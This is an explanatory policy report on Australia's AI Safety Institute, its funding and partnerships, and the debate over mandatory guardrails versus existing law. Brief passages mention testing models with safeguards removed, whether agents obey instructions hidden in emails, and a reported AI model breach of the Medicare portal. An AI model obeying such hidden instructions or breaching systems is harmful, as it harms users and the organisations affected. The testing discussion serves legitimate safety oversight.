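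This is the reasoning behind Good Ancestors' proposal that Australia bid to host a summit and return its agenda to safety. Britain's experience supports the proposal. As host, it put frontier risks at the centre of the Bletchley text and used the summit to launch its own institute. But a host cannot make other governments sign anything stronger than they want to, and another non-binding declaration would give Australian advocates the same kind of promise they already had. A paper from Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* suggests a more lasting role, in which an Australian institute would grow into a regional initiative that helps neighbouring countries build their own expertise.

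The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposes that Australia specialise in verifying that countries obey AI agreements, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Australia has no frontier developers to protect and no use for a rival's secrets, which should make it a more credible inspector than the United States or China. It also has experience in nuclear arms control. In 1996 it rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by taking the blocked text to the United Nations General Assembly, and it now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities.

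The article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A larger difficulty is that no international agreement yet limits frontier AI, so inspectors would have no limits to verify. The nuclear test ban offers some encouragement. Its stations have monitored for nuclear explosions for decades, even though the treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not.

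## The Australian AI Safety Institute: campaign, creation and capacity

Advocates wanted an AI safety institute for economic and security reasons, and because they said Australia had promised one in Seoul. They campaigned for more than a year before ministers announced it in November 2025. The institute is a small unit inside the industry department, with an average budget of about A$7.5 million a year and no power to make companies cooperate.

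### Testing without enforcement

AI safety institutes differ in size and name, but most do four kinds of work:

- Testing: staff give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets.
- Research: they improve the tests and study risks that no test yet covers.
- Advice: they explain the results to ministers and regulators who have no specialists of their own.
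- International liaison: they exchange methods and findings with similar bodies abroad.

Unlike a regulator, an institute cannot demand documents, order a company to change a product or take the company to court unless a law gives the institute those powers. Charlton said the Australian Institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

Australia divides responsibility for car safety in a similar way. A testing body called ANCAP crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, while the federal government can order a recall. A crash tester can always buy a car from a dealer, but an institute needs the developer's permission to test an AI model before its release.

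### The campaign

Most of the campaigning took place under the name Australians for AI Safety, an initiative that the charity Good Ancestors coordinates. Greg Sadler speaks for both. The charity writes the detailed policy papers, while the campaign collects signatures, issues press releases and rates political parties.

In an open letter in July 2023, the campaigners asked Ed Husic, then the industry minister, to recognise catastrophic risk. Britain launched its AI safety institute four months later, which gave them something specific to ask for. In 2024 more than 40 Australian AI experts called for an Australian institute in a joint submission to the Senate inquiry.

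Sadler gave evidence to the inquiry in August 2024 with Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a startup that tests frontier models. Pour told senators that an institute would help create an export industry, and that it could be catastrophic if the government did not deal with the risks. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also saw value in Australia joining the growing group of countries with institutes. After witnesses described what Canada and Britain spend on theirs, the independent senator David Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me", according to Australians for AI Safety.

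Microsoft's support shows how widely the idea appealed, but an institute is easy for a company to support because it places no duties on developers and may spare them from dealing with officials who do not understand their products. Industry was much less welcoming of the mandatory guardrails that the government proposed a month later.

In January 2025 Good Ancestors presented the economic case for an institute to the Treasury. It estimated that AI adoption could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and calculated that an institute would cost only 0.001–0.1% of the benefits. Those percentages make sense as a break-even point. If AI adoption was worth A$45 billion a year, an institute costing A$50 million a year would pay for itself by raising that value by about 0.1%.

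Such a small effect is plausible, but the charity did not show that an institute would affect adoption at all. It reasoned that an institute would make people trust AI more and therefore use it more. But SafeAI's polling suggests that few Australians had heard of the Institute, and it can hardly reassure people who do not know it exists. The Institute's work might still increase trust in AI among regulators and large companies, whose decisions also affect adoption.

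The charity also hoped Australian firms would win a share of the global AI assurance market, which it expected to reach US$276 billion by 2030. It argued that Australia's experience in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity would help. The global forecast is weak evidence of how much of that business Australian firms would win.

Sadler made a more political argument in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, an Open Forum article first published in The Strategist in 2025. He wrote that the United States was deregulating its technology industry, so American developers had become less likely to deal with dangerous capabilities themselves. He thought an Australian AI Act had merit but might provoke the US government. An industry association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had just complained to President Donald Trump about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk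 AI. Sadler argued that an institute would protect Australian interests without that risk.

Sadler judged the politics well, but the argument was awkward for a campaign that wanted both an institute and an Act, because an advocate who describes the institute as the safe choice gives a cautious minister a reason not to pursue the Act.

Three days before the federal election of May 2025, the campaign published a scorecard of the parties' positions on two policies. One was an AI Act with binding duties for developers of high-risk and general-purpose AI. The other was a "well-funded, independent body" to test frontier models, research risks and advise the government. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four parties that fully backed both:

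- the Australian Greens
- the Animal Justice Party
- the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia
- Trumpet of Patriots, a populist party funded by the mining businessman Clive Palmer.

Pocock and some other independents also supported both policies, while the Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". The Coalition accused Labor of inaction without saying what it would do instead, and the scorecard gave both Labor and the Coalition a question mark. The policies had supporters on the left and right, but neither side that could form a government had promised anything. The campaign later reported that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard, which shows some interest but not that the scorecard changed votes.

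On 14 May 2025, Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister, hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens sent him an open letter. They asked for the same two policies and blamed Husic for moving slowly on both, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy.

Business and professional bodies also wanted an institute. In a report on AI investment, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) recommended one that would cover issues ranging from the security of models to crimes committed with AI. In ATSE's *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), its chief executive, Kylie Walker, was pleased that the government had taken up the recommendation. ATSE had released the investment report only a week before the announcement, and Ayres said work on the Institute had been under way for months, so the report probably added support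 to a decision that was already close.

### The announcement and its reception

At the press conference on 25 November 2025, ministers said the Institute would test and monitor models, work with researchers and advise the government on gaps in the law and in its own expertise. Charlton preferred a permanent team to fixed rules, which would "unquestionably be out of date in six months or twelve months' time", according to Ayres's transcript. That objection is fair for rules that name particular techniques or model sizes, but weaker for a duty to report serious incidents, which need not change whenever models do. The Prime Minister announced mandatory standards less than eight months after the press conference.

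Information Age collected reactions to the decision. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, replied "Bravo!" Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland called it "an excellent move" but thought much depended on who led the Institute. He wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" and a focus on frontier safety, because other parts of government already dealt with current risks and adoption. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted the Institute to focus on frontier risks and have enough money for computing power.

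The unions hoped the Institute would help make AI models, including foreign ones, follow Australian law. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called it "an important first step" towards that goal. The government had encouraged this hope by saying that the Institute would ensure companies complied with the law, but the Institute has no enforcement powers. It can only find evidence of a breach and pass it to a regulator.

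The Coalition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the announcement did not make up for Labor's "dithering". He also warned against letting unions use AI as a pretext to interfere in workplaces.

### Staff, partners and first tests

The Institute has three goals, according to its *About us* page: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to emerging harms, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. Its technical partners include CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for electronic intelligence and cyber security. The National AI Centre, another government body, turns the Institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public.

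Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, leads the Institute. She previously led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. The government did not announce her appointment, and Pocock asked why at a Senate hearing. Her background suits questions about autonomous systems and human control, but she lacks the Silicon Valley experience Noetel had hoped for. Some of her staff have worked at Google DeepMind or Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how accidents arise in complex systems, joined as head of safety science research.

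The Institute opened later than ministers had planned. Ayres had expected it to be running early in 2026, but in late May the industry department still described it as "currently being established". In July Charlton said the Institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations". He did not name the models or describe any results, so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

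Charlton also said the Institute is working with the Gradient Institute to study the risks of many AI agents interacting, and is supporting CSIRO's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### What the memorandums promise

Between March and May 2026, Australia signed memorandums of understanding with two governments and two AI companies. These memorandums record what the parties intend to do, and those with Anthropic, Microsoft and Canada state that they create no legal obligations.

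The memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, contains only one undertaking that directly concerns the Institute, for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. Other clauses deal with productivity research, energy for data centres, startups and skills. The signed text does not mention joint evaluations or access to unreleased models (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

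On the day it signed, Anthropic went further and announced that it would share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the Institute and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The Institute cannot enforce this promise, and Anthropic decides which findings to share and when.

Microsoft's memorandum gives the Institute a clearer research subject. Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will discuss methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. It also intends to study with the Institute how people come to rely too heavily on companion chatbots or depend on them emotionally. This research could help protect young users even if Microsoft never shows the Institute an unreleased model.

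Both company agreements were also about investment. A meeting brief released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that Charlton met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2026 to discuss the memorandum and the company's investment plans in Australia. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Ayres and Charlton welcomed Microsoft's A$25 billion investment, more than 800 times the Institute's four-year budget, on the day the government signed its memorandum with the company. Nothing suggests that this has made any of the Institute's tests less strict, but the government has an interest in staying on good terms with these companies, which is a good reason for the Institute to publish its methods and results.

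The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) provides for joint research, shared testing methods and staff exchanges. Each country is to name responsible officials within 30 days, and the two are to agree on a workplan within 180 days. The memorandum provides no money and does not authorise the countries to share classified information. Either can leave with six months' notice.

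The agreement with Britain matters most because Britain's institute has the most experience. The two institutes will share information about new capabilities and good testing practice and do joint research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks* adds that the agreement prepares the way for staff exchanges. An Australian tester who spent six months in London could bring back practical knowledge that is hard to get from documents.

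The United States has obtained more from developers. On 5 May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Institute's American counterpart, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluating models before public release. The developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then see what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. Microsoft signed its American agreement 12 days after its Australian one, so it was evidently willing to offer such access to at least one government.

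### How much money the Institute has

The institute's official budget is A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a budget table produced for a senator. News reports give slightly different figures. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported A$29.9 million over four years, while Weatherall gave A$29.4 million. These two figures are less than 2% apart, and the cause of the differences is unclear. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* wrongly reported nearly A$30 million a year, four times the real amount.

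The official total averages A$7.45 million a year but is spread unevenly. The Institute had A$3.5 million for 2025–26, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years. From 2029–30 it will get A$7.9 million a year, about a tenth less than that average before inflation.

| Institute | Approximate annual budget | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$0.27 |
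| Canada | A$10 million | A$0.24 |
| Singapore | A$11 million | A$1.80 |
| Britain | A$115–120 million | A$1.70 |
| Australia under Kate Chaney's proposal | Up to A$100 million | Up to A$3.60 |

*Per-resident figures assume populations of about 28 million in Australia, 41 million in Canada, 6 million in Singapore and 69 million in Britain.*

The British range comes from Dudley-Nicholson, who reports A$120 million a year, and Weatherall, who reports A$460 million from the 2025 spending review, or A$115 million a year if spread over four years. The Singapore figure also comes from Weatherall, and both writers report A$50 million over five years for Canada.

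Britain is the exception. Canada spends about a third more than Australia in total and slightly less per resident, so Australia's budget is small but not unusual for a middle-sized country. But population is a poor guide to what an institute needs, because a thorough test of a model costs the same whether it protects 28 million people or 69 million. When Pocock questioned the budget, Ayres called it a "substantial investment" and said the Institute would grow stronger over time. The same mid-year budget update gave the public service A$225 million for its own use of AI.

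In an April 2026 article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Kate Chaney proposed spending up to A$100 million a year. She argued that companies that test and certify AI tend to gather in countries with strong institutions. She also argued that good technical advice would save Australia from clumsy regulation, since officials who don't understand a technology tend to restrict it too much.

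Her most concrete argument was that Britain's institute, with 16 times the funding, had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, while Australia had not had the chance. The 16-fold figure is correct, but funding only partly explains the difference in access. Britain had also been building relationships with developers since 2023, which Australia could not match with one generous budget.

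Five weeks later, Anthropic gave the Australian government access to Mythos without any increase in the Institute's funding. Kate Chaney's *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026) describes this as part of an expansion to about 150 organisations in 15 countries. The American and British governments and around 50 American companies already had access. Australia therefore got a powerful model without a large institute, but it had to wait until Britain had finished its tests and published a warning.

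### What potential recruits wanted

Late in 2025 Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about the new Institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported how they answered a question about its scope:

- 58.2% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as privacy loss and bias.
- 30.6% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks.
- 11.2% wanted it to work only on broader harms.

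Nearly nine in ten therefore wanted some work on catastrophic risk, and about seven in ten wanted some on broader harms. Conroy's plan to work on both matches the most popular answer, but that answer doesn't specify how a small staff should divide its time.

Ninety percent of respondents said an overly bureaucratic culture would keep them away, and more than half said the same of funding below A$10 million a year. The Institute sits inside a government department, and its average annual budget is below that level. The most popular attraction, chosen by 67.9%, was the chance to form strong international connections. The agreements with Britain and Canada may help with that.

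Good Ancestors was campaigning for a well-funded institute, and many of the people it polled might have hoped to work there or win research money from it, so they had reasons to ask for more. It is also easier to call something a deal breaker in a poll than to turn down an interesting job, and the Institute has since hired people with experience at leading organisations. Ayres pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are also inside government departments. Recruitment probably depends more on how quickly Conroy can hire people and how freely they can publish.

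The budget limits the number of staff. If each specialist cost A$300,000 a year including overheads, 30 of them would use up the whole A$8.8 million and leave nothing for computing power. Good Ancestors had asked for A$8–50 million a year, so the government's funding is near the bottom of that range.

### Can a small institute test frontier models?

An AI safety institute can test models without legal powers. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. Britain's published agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, is no more binding than Australia's with Anthropic. The institute's staff attribute developers' cooperation to the quality of their tests. A developer has good reason to hand over a model if the testers will find faults that its own staff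 missed.

Australia has yet to show that it can offer this, but it could do so with knowledge that developers lack. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* says that government testers at national institutes can draw on secret information about how terrorists or foreign spies operate. The Institute's links with the Australian Signals Directorate could give it that advantage in cyber security, even with a small staff.

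Money is a more serious limit. Britain's institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An AI agent can do more when it has more computing power to reason and retry. A tester who stops after ten failed attempts may report that a model cannot break into a network, when an attacker who paid for a thousand attempts would succeed. If a small institute cannot afford enough attempts, a reassuring result can be worse than no result, because ministers may rely on it.

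The Institute can reduce this danger by reporting how much computing power each test used and by treating a pass as provisional. A finding that a model is dangerous is much safer to rely on. If a test that used little computing power shows that a model can break into a hospital's computers, a test that uses more will not overturn that finding.

Specialising would also help. Britain's evaluation of Mythos interested many other governments, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain planned to share its lessons. Australia gains little by repeating the same test with a fraction of the money. It could instead identify which Australian systems a newly discovered AI ability threatens, study how groups of agents behave, or test models' knowledge of agricultural diseases, where one respondent to the Good Ancestors poll thought Australia's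 quarantine expertise would be useful. Specialising would also answer CEPA's concern that many national institutes could burden companies with overlapping tests and conflicting standards.

Some useful testing needs no special access. The Institute can buy access to a commercial model after its release, as any business can, or download an open-weight one. It could then check whether a popular chatbot encourages self-harm, or whether an agent sold to Australian companies follows instructions hidden in an email. Testing after release couldn't keep a dangerous open-weight model off the internet, but the Institute could still warn hospitals, banks and regulators in time.

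For the most capable unreleased models, Australia will depend on developers' goodwill and on what Britain and the United States choose to share. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* treats this dependence as something to manage. That view is realistic, but it weakens Sadler's argument that an institute would end the country's reliance on others. Although the Institute does not give Australia control, it makes the country a better-informed customer and partner, which is worth A$7.5 million a year.

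The Institute's lack of legal powers matters most when a company wants to hide an incident. A developer that volunteers a model for testing can still keep quiet about one, and the Institute could not have compelled OpenAI to report its model's breach of the Medicare portal in June 2026. According to iTnews, the government proposed a separate regulator in November, which could demand such reports if parliament gives it the power. The regulator would still need staff who can judge whether a company's account of its model is true, and the Institute is the obvious place to find them.

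## Existing law or a new AI law: the Productivity Commission and industry case

The Institute can find a fault in a model, but only a law can make a company fix it or compensate the people it harms. Business groups and the Productivity Commission say Australia already has most of the laws it needs. Unions, many legal scholars and a Senate committee have asked for a new law written for AI.

### One complaint under three laws

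Under a technology-neutral law, an employer who refuses to hire women breaks the law whether a manager or a computer program rejects them. Geoff Webb, a researcher at Monash University, defended this approach in an interview with Dudley-Nicholson for *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. If an AI system shouldn't do something, Webb said, "then no system should do it". He also said a law only for AI would encourage lawyers to argue that a product is not AI.

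Suppose a woman pays for an app that finds her job openings and ranks her application for employers. The company advertises fair treatment, but its model has learned from past hiring decisions and ranks women lower for engineering jobs. (Amazon abandoned a real hiring tool that favoured men.) She could complain under three laws:

- Consumer law forbids misleading claims, so she could seek compensation for the false promise of fairness.
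- Discrimination law forbids treating her worse because of her sex, whether a person or a model does the ranking.
- Privacy law limits what the company may do with the personal details in her application.

So far the case for existing law holds. In October 2025 the Australian Treasury finished a review of AI and consumer law. Its *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) says consumers will have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones, with "a handful of minor changes" to make the rules clearer. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law* notes that the reviewers still thought AI's autonomy and opacity could increase risks to consumers.

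These laws are hard for her to use. A single rejection doesn't reveal the pattern, which only someone who can see thousands of rankings would notice. The app company may have built its product on another developer's model and be unable to explain the results. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) recognised these problems, warning that people would struggle to prove their cases, that responsibility was unclear, and that many existing laws place duties on the businesses that use AI but not on its developers.

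Privacy law might not help her at all, because most businesses with an annual turnover below A$3 million are exempt. From 10 December 2026, businesses the law does cover must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions they largely automate (Australian Government, 2026). She would then learn that software ranks applicants, but not why it ranked her so low. A court's decision would also be hard to predict, because Australia has had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law, as Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) point out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*.

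These are failures of existing law, and new technology-neutral laws could address at least some of them. Parliament could, for example, give every rejected applicant a right to an explanation, whether a person or a program made the decision. It is harder to see how a technology-neutral law could make developers test a model before release, a requirement the government proposed in 2024.

### The voluntary standard and the ten guardrails

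The industry department released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in August 2024. Its ten practices for organisations that develop or use AI are based on an international management standard and an American risk framework. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. In October 2025 the government condensed the ten practices into six in its Guidance for AI Adoption.

In September 2024 the government proposed making nearly the same list compulsory for high-risk AI, because most people who responded to an earlier consultation thought voluntary principles were no longer enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI to use) would have to:

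1. publish a process that makes clear who is accountable
2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
4. test models and monitor them in use
5. make sure people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI or its decisions
7. let affected people challenge the results
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
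9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. certify that they comply.

Only the tenth mandatory guardrail differed from its voluntary counterpart, which asks organisations to consult the people their AI affects. The mandatory one would have required certification, which developers might have been allowed to do themselves or the government might have required from an outside assessor. For frontier AI, the ninth guardrail would also have required anyone training a very large model with potentially dangerous abilities to tell the government.

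The guardrails would have helped the job seeker only if the app counted as high-risk. In that case, the sixth would have required that she be told AI had ranked her, the seventh would have given her a way to object, and the ninth would have required that the evidence be kept.

An AI system could be high-risk because of its use or because of its general abilities. For uses that a company could foresee, it would have had to consider possible harm to:

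- a person's human rights
- physical or mental health and safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar importance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then have weighed how severe and widespread the harm could be. Software used to assess workers' performance and decide whether they keep their jobs might qualify, while software that fills in payroll forms probably would not. These principles were more flexible than a fixed list, but they left companies to make difficult judgements about their own products.

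General-purpose models needed separate treatment because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed covering every such model, but asked whether it should set a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* said the description of these models "lacks specificity". Without a threshold, a modest model for drafting emails could face the same duties as a frontier model. For groups worried about catastrophe, the treatment of general-purpose models was the most important part of the proposal. The department cited the possibility of catastrophic harm, for example through weapons, as a reason to act before harm occurs.

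The government could have introduced the guardrails by amending existing laws one at a time, passing a framework law for existing regulators to enforce, or passing a single AI Act. It gave the public about a month to comment.

### The Productivity Commission's argument

In its interim report of August 2025, the Productivity Commission told the government to pause the guardrails and treat AI-specific law as "a last resort", according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. The Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), repeated the advice on 19 December, after the government had shelved the guardrails, so only the interim report could have affected that decision.

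The argument starts from the claim that few AI harms are entirely new. People faked images and manipulated public opinion long before AI, which mainly makes both cheaper. On this view, regulators should ask how much risk AI adds. The argument fits deepfakes and scams well, but it is less convincing for biological attacks and loss of control, which the Commission lists as possible harms but never tests against existing law.

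The Commission then argues that existing law either covers these harms or could do so after changes. It describes four kinds of gap, each with its own remedy:

- AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common. Parliament should prohibit the harm itself, as it did in 2024 when it made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.
- A law may not apply to AI. Parliament should clarify the wording. Reviews of consumer law and medicines law both found that "manufacturer" might need a new definition.
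- A law applies, but AI makes breaches more frequent, as it may with fraud. The government should first try stronger enforcement or higher penalties.
- AI makes it hard to establish who is liable. Reviewers should work out the answer for each area of law.

The deepfake law is the Commission's best example, but even there technology-neutral law was not enough. The law punishes people who share the images, and the government has since promised to restrict access to "nudify" apps, a measure against a particular kind of software. The Commission accepts that some technologies need their own rules. Australia requires imported car models to meet design standards before anyone can drive them on its roads, because general law would not adequately protect people from defective designs. Advocates of rules for frontier models could make the same case, since businesses that use a model, like people who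 buy a car, cannot inspect it for faults.

The Productivity Commission's evidence that regulation deters innovation comes mainly from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Studies found that after it took effect, European firms reduced their data storage by 26% relative to American firms, technology venture investment fell by 24%, and the number of new apps entering the global market halved. The Commission concedes that most of these studies measure short-term effects. A larger problem is that the European law is broadly technology-neutral, since it protects personal data whatever system processes it. The studies are good evidence that demanding regulation can be costly, but they don't show that an AI-specific law would cost more than a technology-neutral law with similar duties.

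The Commission concluded that the government should complete its gap analyses first, amend existing laws next, and consider an AI law only for the gaps that remain. It objected that the guardrails took no account of existing regulation, could treat common chatbots as high-risk, and regulated companies' processes without directly preventing harm.

In the last and most contentious objection, the ADM+S Centre told the Commission that AI is so complex and opaque that existing laws need an overarching AI law to work. A duty to keep records, for example, could give the job seeker the evidence she needs to prove discrimination, though it would not prevent it. The Commission replied that not every existing law needs this support, and that companies already do similar paperwork in fields such as medical devices. The existing paperwork is a good reason to exempt those fields from a general duty, but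 a weaker reason to have no such duty at all.

Doing the gap analyses first would avoid duplication but take time, and the Commission set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". The Human Technology Institute at UTS suggested working on the guardrails and a quick gap analysis at the same time. Reviews by individual agencies may also miss problems that no agency is responsible for, which was the main concern of the experts in Good Ancestors' Stress Test.

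### How the Commission reached A$116 billion

The Commission's best-known number is its estimate that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over the next decade. This is an increase in annual output, not a ten-year total: it equals 4.3% of Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2023–24. The Productivity Commission adapted a method used by the American economist Daron Acemoglu:

1. AI could affect 20% of work tasks.
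2. Using it would be profitable for 70% of those tasks, so businesses would adopt it for 14% of all tasks.
3. Productivity in those tasks would rise by 16.4%.
4. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% gain in multifactor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital.
5. Dividing by labour's share of income, 53%, allows for the extra investment that would follow and gives 4.3%.

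The result depends heavily on the second step. Acemoglu used 23%, from a study of image-recognition systems at 2022 prices. The Commission chose 70% because computing is getting cheaper and many firms can share one product. It assumed that half of adoption would be custom systems, profitable for 50% of tasks, and half would be ready-made products, profitable for 90%.

| Assumption | Multifactor productivity gain | Extra annual GDP |
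|---|---|---|
| Commission's estimate | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
| Same method with Acemoglu's 23% | 0.75% | About A$38 billion |
| Lowest published estimate | 0.5% | A$26 billion |
| Highest published estimate | 13% | About A$655 billion |

*The Commission calculated the A$116 billion and A$26 billion figures. The other two GDP figures apply its formula.*

The Commission considers 2.3% a likely minimum. By contrast, Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy* (2026) describes modelling by the consultancy EY in which AI would add at most A$116 billion. Much of the evidence about individual tasks comes from older and far weaker models, which is a reason to expect more than the Commission did. But firms can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

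Whatever the right figure is, it measures the value of AI, not the cost of the guardrails. The Commission says it could not directly estimate the effect of AI policy reforms. If the guardrails reduced the gains by a tenth, they would cost about A$12 billion a year by the end of the decade, but nobody has shown that they would have that effect. They might even have increased adoption. Dudley-Nicholson reported that in an August 2025 poll of more than 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation, 68% said clear laws would make them more likely to trust AI, although more trust may not lead to more use.

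The estimate also does not show who would benefit. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025), the media union MEAA disputes the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises wages. This matters for the choice of law because workers who expect to lose from AI have little reason to accept weaker protection in exchange for growth.

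### What businesses wanted

Damian Kassabgi, chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, said the country needed an AI strategy and plan, but "we don't need an AI act". He told Dudley-Nicholson that privacy intrusion, copyright infringement and defamation are already illegal, so the government would do better to train regulators to apply current law. The Business Council of Australia, Amazon, National Australia Bank and the retail group Wesfarmers also told the Commission that mandatory rules should wait for the gap analyses.

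Firms had different reasons for concern, as comments cited in the Productivity Commission's final report show:

- Westpac, a bank, said financial companies already face extensive rules, many of which apply when they use AI.
- The Australian Information Industry Association preferred existing law, but could accept principles-based rules if the government developed them with industry. For now, it said, any new law should cover only high-risk uses.
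- MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know when the guardrails might start, what would count as high-risk and which company in the supply chain would be liable.
- Montu, a healthcare company, feared excessive regulation but said a lack of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

Businesses were not united on pausing AI-specific law. Free TV Australia, which represents commercial broadcasters, supported the gap analyses but had reservations about the pause. Many large companies, including Microsoft, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank, said they already followed practices similar to the guardrails. That weakens the claim that the guardrails would have been a heavy burden on large firms, though documentation and certification would still have cost money. Small firms without compliance staff were more likely to find them burdensome.

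Several of these complaints were about uncertainty, which can come from government delay as well as from an AI law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in August 2025 that people in the industry had told him they were holding back investment because of the government's "dithering". They worried about breaking rules that the government had not yet set. Walsh could accept either a new law or stricter application of existing ones, as long as the government decided. The evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with what MYOB and Montu told the Commission. A clear AI law could therefore be better for investment than years of reviews, though a vague one could be worse.

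### The Senate committee and the legal scholars

The Senate committee had already taken the opposite view to the Commission in November 2024. Its main recommendation, a dedicated law on high-risk AI for the whole economy, corresponds to the most ambitious of the industry department's three options. Its 13 recommendations also covered workers, creative industries, automated decisions and data centres.

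Many lawyers agreed that existing law was inadequate. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) called Australia's laws and its systems for enforcing them unfit for purpose, and noted that the government agreed. The Law Council of Australia, in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), warned of harms that current law might not adequately remedy. However, Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie University thought it better to check existing law for gaps than to pass an AI law, because AI's uses were so varied and complex, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

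Reviews of existing law were far from complete when the government made its choice. In August 2025 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had promised a gap analysis to determine whether Australia needed "one overarching bill". By December the Productivity Commission knew of completed reviews by only three bodies: the health department, the medicines regulator and the Treasury. The Reserve Bank and the banking regulator were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. The Commission's list supports Bello y Villarino and Fraser, who wrote three months later that the limits of existing law had not been addressed systematically, "if at all".

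### The National AI Plan and what replaced the guardrails

The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said the mandatory guardrails were on hold while the government used existing law (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The government had called the regulatory system unfit for the risks of AI fifteen months earlier, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources now described "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks".

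Several smaller measures took the guardrails' place:

- Regulators would report any gaps in the law to the new Institute.
- Ministers would continue with separate reforms to consumer, privacy and online safety law.
- Businesses would receive voluntary guidance, including advice on labelling AI-generated content.
- The government would use its general crisis framework for a major AI incident.

None of these measures required a company to test a high-risk system before release. The department said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, but did not say what would demonstrate that need.

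The Coalition was glad there would be no AI Act, but its deputy leader, Ted O'Brien, complained that the Plan contained no national gap analysis. David Shoebridge of the Greens called it a "toothless tiger" that put corporate profits first. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, told IDM that applying neutral laws to AI agents was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". Businesses had fewer new duties, but the law firm MinterEllison warned them that expectations about testing and oversight were still rising.

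The Australian Government took the same position in its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee. It grouped the recommendations by theme and described its existing work, without accepting or rejecting each one.

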